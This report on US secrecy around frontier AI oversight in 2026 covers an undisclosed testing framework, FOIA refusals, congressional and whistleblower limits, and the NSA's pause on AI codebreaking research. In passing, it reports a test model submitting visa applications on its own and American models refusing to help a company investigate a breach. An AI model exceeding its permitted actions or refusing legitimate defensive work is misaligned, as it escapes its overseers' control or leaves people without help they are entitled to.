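Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, had written to the administration at the start of August. Senator Mark Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They put nine questions and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Among other things they wanted to know:

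- what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous to release or export;
- which laws they rely on, including when they privately ask a developer to change a model, and how they keep a record of such requests;
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can present its own evidence, and how it can appeal.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. They also described a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the American models' safeguards, and publishing the framework would not have prevented them, though the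 senators suspected that government pressure was making developers overcautious.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the release of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions. The signatories warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could let those companies shape their own regulation. They also argued that Congress needed the text because it was writing an AI law.

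A week later, a group of organisations went further in a letter to the Senate, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do", and asked for compulsory audits by independent evaluators. Publishing the framework would not meet that demand, because it would show how the government tests models but not the results.

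Europe has a published alternative. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. Developers can read those powers in the statute and challenge their use. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Publishing the rules therefore doesn't guarantee that a government gets more access.

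In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the still-unpublished framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

### The report of rejected models

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026), a co-founder of Axios, wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. The article was mainly about codebreaking research, but VandeHei added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear why officials kept it quiet.

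He did not name or count the models, or attribute that sentence to anyone. "Pulled back" could include cases that are already public, such as the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the delay to GPT-5.6. "Rejected" suggests something different, but nothing in the June order lets officials reject a model. They can ask a developer to wait, and the letter of 12 June gives companies good reason to agree. Legally, the decision would then be the developer's, and there might be no order to appeal against or publish.

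If the report is right, the government has been acting on its own tests instead of taking developers' word that a model is safe. Outsiders cannot judge whether it acted well. It may have stopped a model that would have helped criminals shut down hospitals, or delayed a useful product because of a faulty test. Developers have little reason to correct the record, since news of a rejection could worry customers and investors.

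Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, had made a similar allegation three months earlier. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, said that the executive branch was deciding which models companies could release, "when, and to whom". The group was suing to see the framework and had not seen evidence of particular refusals, so the complaint does not corroborate Axios.

### The Super Intelligence Force

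On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he was trying to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute with Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

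The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

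Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", though the leaders have no obvious legal power to punish a late report. Clayton said their work builds on an accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September, which Trump calls "morally binding".

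Officials would learn from incident reports about events inside companies that no benchmark can detect. But the companies would write these reports themselves, and if a developer failed to notice an incident or chose not to report it, officials would not know that a report was missing. A developer might also hesitate to send Michael bad news, because in March he had held Anthropic's statements to the press against the company.

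VandeHei thinks Clayton almost certainly got the job in part because he oversees the NSA. An intelligence chief can quickly bring secret evidence into AI policy, but he also leads an organisation that keeps most of its records classified. The task force has not publicly committed to sending its conclusions to Congress.

### What members of Congress can see

Senators and representatives do not apply for clearances because the executive branch treats their election as sufficient, though House members must first swear an oath not to disclose secrets. The need-to-know rule still applies to them, and the agency that holds a document or the committee that received it usually decides who needs to see it. Their staff do need clearances.

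| Who | What they can ordinarily see |
|---|---|
| Members of the two intelligence committees | Most intelligence activities, which agencies must report to them by law |
| Party leaders and the senior members of those committees, known as the Gang of Eight | The most sensitive covert operations, sometimes before other members or instead of them |
| Members of the armed services committees and those who set defence budgets | Secret military programmes, including much of the NSA's work |
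| Other members | Briefings that an agency or a committee agrees to give |
| Committee staff | Material for their committee's work, if they hold the right clearance |
| Personal aides | In the Senate, one aide per senator may be cleared for compartmented intelligence; House aides have generally had less access |

This division fits AI badly. The commerce committees write technology law and oversee CAISI, but most of their members don't routinely see NSA material. Representative Lori Trahan, who sits on the House commerce committee, told The Daily Signal it was disappointing that the White House had blocked the framework's release. The intelligence committees are entitled to hear about "intelligence activities", but it isn't obvious that this includes testing a commercial product for the Treasury and other agencies. An agency could use that doubt to brief as few people as possible.

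A member of Congress who does learn a secret can do little with it in public. The House or Senate can discipline members who reveal secrets, party leaders can take away their committee seats, and agencies can become much less forthcoming. The Constitution does protect members from prosecution for what they say in the chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it.

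Members of Congress have lawful ways to release or discuss classified information, but they are slow. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to release it. The president then has five days to object, and the full Senate may have to decide. The House intelligence committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Either chamber can also debate classified information in secret session, but members can't then discuss it with voters.

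Senator Ron Wyden's experience shows how this can limit debate. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not contradict him. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the collection.

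A senator who had seen a worrying secret score for an AI model could call for stricter rules, but could not explain why they were urgent or ask an uncleared university scientist whether the test was any good. An opponent could quote the developer's published results, which anyone may discuss.

### Freedom of information law

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The law does not cover Congress or private companies, and it has nine exemptions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework in August. Protect Democracy filed its own request on 7 August, sued on 1 September and later narrowed the request to four kinds of records. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch was choosing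 winners in the AI industry without oversight and had a history of retaliating against AI companies.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter of 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one in full:

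| Record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, which officials cited as the record of their legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage", which falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret. With high-level approval, they can classify a document even after someone has requested it. But if the framework was classified on 4 August, everyone who read it at the meeting should have held a clearance, and a judge might ask whether they did.

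Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold what another statute protects. Here they cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields threat information that companies share with the government. It is less clear how that law covers a policy that officials wrote themselves. A much broader statute from 1959 lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its own activities, classified or not. Moving decisions about AI models from CAISI to the NSA therefore also moved the records to an agency much better protected from requests.

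Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to use. The government no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm if the company keeps the information private and supplied it on an assurance of privacy. A developer that wants to keep its testing terms from the public can therefore ask for such an assurance when it hands over a model. The exemption fits a customer list well, but it fits a government scientist's own finding about a model less well, unless the finding would reveal how the model works.

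Exemption 5 covers legal advice and internal deliberation, but generally not a final policy that an agency follows. The White House announced that the framework was finished and then explained it to companies, which weakens any claim that it is an internal draft. However, officials need only one valid exemption to withhold it, and judges rarely overrule them on classification. No court appeared to have ruled on the refusals by early November.

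Protect Democracy, which had lawyers, received its refusal 84 days after making its request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days, longer than some AI models stay at the frontier.

### What a cleared employee may disclose

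If an engineer at a developer holds a clearance, works on a secret government test and concludes that someone is hiding an alarming result, the engineer is not allowed to tell a reporter or an uncleared colleague. The engineer can report this to the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing inside the agency.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how employees of the NSA and similar agencies can bring complaints to Congress. It covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse in running an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass on the complaint accurately, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow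 its instructions on handling classified information.

This procedure may not suit an AI company's staff. The act covers employees of the agencies and of their contractors, and a developer that lends a model under a voluntary agreement may not be a contractor. The act also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and officials could treat a dispute over whether to release a model as one. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence still withheld it from Congress for weeks, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it didn't concern an intelligence activity.

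The engineer is freer to disclose what the company learned by itself, since a clearance does not make a developer's own research classified. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. Building a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal, so this protection may not help. A 2025 California law protects some safety staff at frontier developers who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

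The two kinds of knowledge are hard to keep apart. Someone who has seen a secret score and then speaks publicly about the same model's dangers may seem to confirm the score. People with access to compartmented intelligence must also submit related writing to the government for review before publishing it. A cautious engineer would therefore say nothing. Giving security clearances to a company's best safety researchers gets the government better advice, but it may silence the people whose warnings would be most useful to the public.

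### Who could check one claim

A developer might tell officials that its newest model is close to being able to break into a power company's control systems without human help. Whether anyone else can check that claim depends on who has the model and the test.

| | Public weights and public test | Proprietary model | Classified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the test? | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer and the testers it admits, plus customers once the model is on sale | Cleared officials, with a model the developer supplies |
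| Can they remove the safeguards? | Yes, by retraining the model | Only if the developer provides such a version | Usually only if the developer provides such a version |
| Who can check the grading? | Any expert | Readers of whatever the developer allows testers to publish | Other cleared experts, if the agency asks them |
| What can Congress learn? | Everything, with help from any scientist | What the developer and testers choose to tell it | What the agency tells a limited number of members |

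If a model's weights are public, a sceptical university laboratory could repeat the test and publish a different result within weeks, without needing permission. A serious drawback is that a criminal can also run the model and remove its safeguards.

If the model is proprietary and unreleased, the laboratory cannot test it. CAISI or a private evaluator such as METR may get access, but on the developer's terms, which for METR have included a veto on publication.

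A classified test could give the best answer of the three, since the NSA knows how real control systems fail. But the result would still need interpretation. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the model completes the first seven. One expert might call that close, while another might point out that most human attackers fail in the last three stages. A third might want to know how fast the previous two models had improved. If the result were public, the experts could debate it and legislators could follow the debate. When it is secret, only a few officials debate it, if they do at all, and everyone else learns only whether the model crossed the threshold.

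Developers and agencies could also have reasons to exaggerate a model's danger. A developer that calls its model dangerous advertises how powerful it is, and an agency that agrees gains influence and early access. The claim may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to let someone who has neither check it.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who advised President Biden's National Security Council on legal matters, developed the best-known argument about this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its builders cannot fully explain. The second is national security secrecy, which stops outsiders from seeing what officials do. Together they make it very hard for legislators, courts and the public to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, or to make them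 justify their decisions.

Deeks is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, for example to choose military targets or sift intelligence. Model testing differs because the testers are trying to see into the first box, the model itself. What they find is then classified, and much of the rest is commercially confidential. Her argument still applies to the decision that follows, because if the NSA asks a developer to hold back a model, outsiders can examine neither the model nor the NSA's reasons.

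One reply is that secret programmes already have overseers. Intelligence committees can question the NSA's director behind closed doors and cut the agency's budget. Inspectors general can demand documents and publish unclassified findings. In 2014, Homeland Security's inspector general did so for the service that shares secret cyber warnings. That year, a federal privacy board also published a detailed account of an NSA surveillance programme after getting many facts declassified. Britain's AI Security Institute regularly publishes models' results without revealing its tests. These cases show that officials can explain their conclusions while keeping the questions secret.

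To be effective, these overseers must be independent and know what to look for. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Committee members have few cleared staff who understand machine learning, and members can't ask about a rejected model they have never heard of. An agency that writes its own unclassified summary can also leave out its mistakes.

Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI as Congress regulates covert action. The president must approve each covert operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. A similar rule for model reviews could require officials to notify Congress in writing, with reasons, whenever they ask a developer to delay, change or withhold a model. The committees could then compare the notices with what developers told them, and learn the exact number of models described as "several".

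## The pause on AI codebreaking research and the proposed clearance rule, October to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked three frontier developers to pause research that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in encryption. By December it was considering whether to require security clearances for such work. Other channels gave company staff clearances so that they could read classified government information, but under the proposed rule staff would need clearances to continue their own company's research.

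The NSA has confirmed that companies told it about discoveries affecting encryption. Most of what the public knows about the pause and the proposed rules comes from unnamed sources.

### From private talks to a public warning

The talks began in the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not specify whether that means enough to discover an attack or enough to carry one out.

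The government was already replacing older encryption because it feared quantum computers, which could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary machines. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June, giving agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Around the end of September, the NSA announced measures under that order and named quantum computing as the threat.

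By then, or soon after, the agency had asked the companies to stop. Citing two sources, Reuters reported on 6 December that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). OpenAI had paused as well. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted only a small team, in close coordination with the agency, to do any further work (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). The newspaper dated the request only to "recent weeks", which fits Google's pause better than Anthropic's. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied.

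The story became public over nine days. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, sets out the order of the main press reports, and the official statements fall between them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information reported that OpenAI had paused some cryptography research. Anthropic published papers on a different branch of the subject. |
| 2 December | The NSA urged a faster move to new encryption and revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries. |
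| 3 December | NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement. The New York Times reported the NSA's request for a pause. |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses. |
| 6 December | Axios reported the talks since the summer, and Reuters reported the proposed rules. |
| 8 December | The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. |

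The NSA addressed its warning of 2 December to people who run or supply national security systems, the government's classified and military networks. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that those systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. The warning still came sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare", as quoted by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

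On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the guidance in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

### What the companies found

When someone logs in to a bank, their computer and the bank's have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. They use mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a problem about points on a curve and need much shorter keys. The same methods produce digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a bitcoin payment is genuine.

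In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Engineers can often patch a software bug within days, but they can only deal with a mathematical weakness by switching to longer keys or a different algorithm in every system that matters.

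The companies did not name the affected systems, publish their methods or give exact dates, so outsiders tried to infer the details. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be adequate for a while. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum method would be a serious threat only alongside a big advance in quantum machines, and nobody had announced one.

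Matishak and Martin weaken his first inference by pointing out that none of the algorithms on the NSA's list was approved for national security systems anyway, so the agency had reason to want them gone whatever the companies had found. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives Valsorda some support. He had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays this along with Schneier's caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

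Cryptographers call a system broken once somebody finds an attack well below its intended strength, even if no computer could carry the attack out. A 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. Suppose an attacker had a computer able to do a billion billion steps a second:

| Steps the attack needs | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸, the intended strength | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
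| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major research result but would harm nobody for now, while one that took 2⁸⁰ would be an emergency for every bank that used the curve. These figures are illustrations, and the public doesn't know how serious the real discoveries are or whether they concern curves. The official assurance about immediate threats suggests they are closer to the first case. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Faisal's summary of the press reports, RSA with ordinary 2,048-bit keys also remained unbroken.

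### Why post-quantum encryption matters here

NIST had already adopted replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies said these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses they found. An organisation that moves to them therefore protects itself against both threats. The NSA's guidance allows larger versions of the old algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

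Migration takes years because encryption is built into so many things. The NSA warned that some devices check their own basic software with algorithms that are hard to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because this step is costly, it is better evidence that they take the findings seriously than the wording of their statement.

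Replacement also doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they are able to. A diplomat can't re-encrypt cables that were intercepted last year, so those cables stay secret only as long as the attackers have no way to decrypt them.

Anthropic caused confusion on 30 November by publishing papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which the main post-quantum standards are based. Anthropic reported that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but saw no threat to anything in use, and NIST said it remained confident in its standards. The joint statement described the secret weaknesses as unrelated to this work. Anthropic's codebreaking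 research was reportedly on hold when the papers came out, so it had probably either finished them before the pause or excluded lattice research from it.

### The rules under consideration

Reuters reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. They include:

- US government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- limits on the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
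- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding in AI-backed codebreaking.

Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. If adopted, the clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the government's failed export controls of the 1990s.

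The legal basis is hard to guess, since no born-secret law covers cryptography. A contract would be the simplest basis. If small teams like the one the New York Times described did their codebreaking research under an NSA contract, officials could classify the results and require team members to hold clearances. Export controls could keep the work from foreigners but not from other Americans.

A clearance rule would also be slow to put into effect, because a first Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. Unless officials granted temporary access or relied on people who already held clearances, the wait could be longer than a company's estimated lead.

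The citizenship rule for clearances would also cause problems because many leading cryptographers are not American. Reuters' other source said that some non-American cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once it was classified. Companies would have to seek exemptions or limit the research to American staff.

The limits on users may come about without regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards are hard to apply because a professor checking whether a cipher is secure asks much the same questions as a criminal trying to break it. They also don't cover models whose weights are public.

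The reports leave out what would happen after a first look, which sounds like the mildest of the three. The NSA might have a week to comment or might keep a finding for years. In the voluntary review scheme of the early 1980s, authors could publish regardless of the agency's advice. Nobody has reported whether AI companies would have the same freedom.

The NSA told Lotz on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It added that it was working with the companies on research that improves national security, so that they could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The passages Lotz quotes do not mention encryption or clearances. The agency may mean that the companies agreed to stop one narrow line of work while everything else continued. That would be consistent with what Reuters reported, although "full speed" would not describe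 the work of the cryptographers who had to stop.

### Arguments for delay

The case for the pause is that encryption takes a long time to replace. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker privately and wait some weeks before publishing, so that a fix is ready. A flaw in widely used mathematics calls for the same private warning and delay on a much larger scale. If the companies had published a method in October, criminals and foreign intelligence services could have studied it while nearly every bank, hospital and government office still depended on the old encryption.

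VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress, and he notes that the developers oversee their own security. A pause addresses this risk by preventing new results that could be stolen. It also helps protect messages that adversaries have already stored.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide that they should settle "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. The podcast belongs to the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who had complained in 2024 that officials were ready to classify whole areas of mathematics. The clearance proposal comes closer than any other known policy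 to what Andreessen described.

### Objections from cryptographers and the industry

Reuters' sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, whose work is at a standstill just when attention has turned to weaknesses in long-established algorithms. On 7 December, Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

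Their main argument is that others will find the same weaknesses. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. The companies' experience supports him, since OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within months without working together, though they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones. The two companies had reportedly just agreed to slow down, but their statement also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

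The dates make a long pause look hard to defend. If Chinese developers really are about 90 days behind, an American pause might gain a few months, but the federal deadlines for the most important systems are more than three years away. Even a lag four times as long would leave most of that period uncovered. The comparison is rough, because an equally capable model would find nothing unless someone directed it at the right problem and paid for the computing power. Still, a short delay tied to a fast migration makes much more sense than a clearance rule with no end date. During a pause, people who rely on encryption also lose the warnings that further American research would have given them.

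Soghoian's essay of 4 December is mainly about the public's need to know. NIST had not named any algorithm, and the confidence it expressed seemed to concern Anthropic's published papers rather than the secret findings. Academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet about the secret findings. As he understood it, those who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He feared that organisations would panic and upgrade in a hurry, which costs more than a planned upgrade and can bring down important systems.

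Reactions that week support part of this. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that he could not give all the details and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the change a strategic priority, not an emergency. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to new encryption, as the NSA wanted.

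A first-look rule would worsen the NSA's conflict between exploiting flaws and getting them fixed. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret. If so, earlier disclosure could have prevented the rush. He has no evidence that the NSA withheld them, and only people with access to classified information could tell. The government decides whether to disclose security flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but he considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks.

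The NSA's conduct in December is evidence against the worst version of this concern. It gave its advice earlier than the companies had expected, even though every organisation that follows the advice becomes harder for it to spy on. But by then at least two companies knew of weaknesses, so the NSA could no longer count on keeping them secret. Under a first-look rule, it would learn of the next discovery while fewer people knew, and would have more to gain from keeping it secret.

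### What the NSA could check for itself

Officials first learned of the weaknesses from the developers, who found them while testing unreleased models and chose to report them. There is no public evidence that a government test had detected them.

Once it had the report, the NSA was in a much better position than most recipients of such accounts. A mathematical attack is far easier to check than to discover, and checking it doesn't require access to the model that found it. The NSA describes itself as the largest American employer of mathematicians. But the companies also told officials things that no mathematician can confirm from a proof:

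| What a developer might report | How the NSA could check it |
|---|---|
| An algorithm has a weakness | Follow the argument and try the attack on much smaller keys |
| The attack needs a certain amount of computing power | Work out the cost from the method |
| A stronger model could probably go further | Test that model, or wait |
| The company has reported everything it found | Inspect its research records |
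| The company has stopped looking | Monitor what its models and computers are doing |

The NSA could therefore confirm the discoveries, but it would still have had to trust the companies about how far their models might go and whether the research had stopped. The claim that alarmed officials in the summer, that the companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, was partly a forecast of what the models might do. A clearance rule would do little to reduce the NSA's need to trust the companies, because it would give the agency no right to inspect their computers.

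There is also no public account of what checks the NSA did. In their joint statement of 2 December, the three offices said they had assessed, "in consultation with" the technology companies, that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Consulting the companies was sensible, because the discoverers know their method best, but it means the official reassurance may rest partly on the judgement of the companies whose work prompted it.

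The companies' statement was not independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and the White House promoted their statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised the cooperation. The public therefore heard two matching accounts from parties that had coordinated what to reveal. Because the companies withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, outsiders cannot calculate how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

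British cyber officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and repeated that it posed no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai. A second government thus supported the claims, but it gave outside cryptographers no evidence to examine, and its officials may have been relying on what the Americans told them.

Anthropic, by contrast, showed its lattice results that same week to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, and then published them. By 4 December independent experts had assessed the work, and anyone could read why they thought the new standards were safe. Secrecy prevents that kind of check on the findings behind the NSA's warning. A hospital deciding how much to spend on new encryption, and how soon, has to choose between Prince's advice and Joyce's without knowing what either had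 seen.
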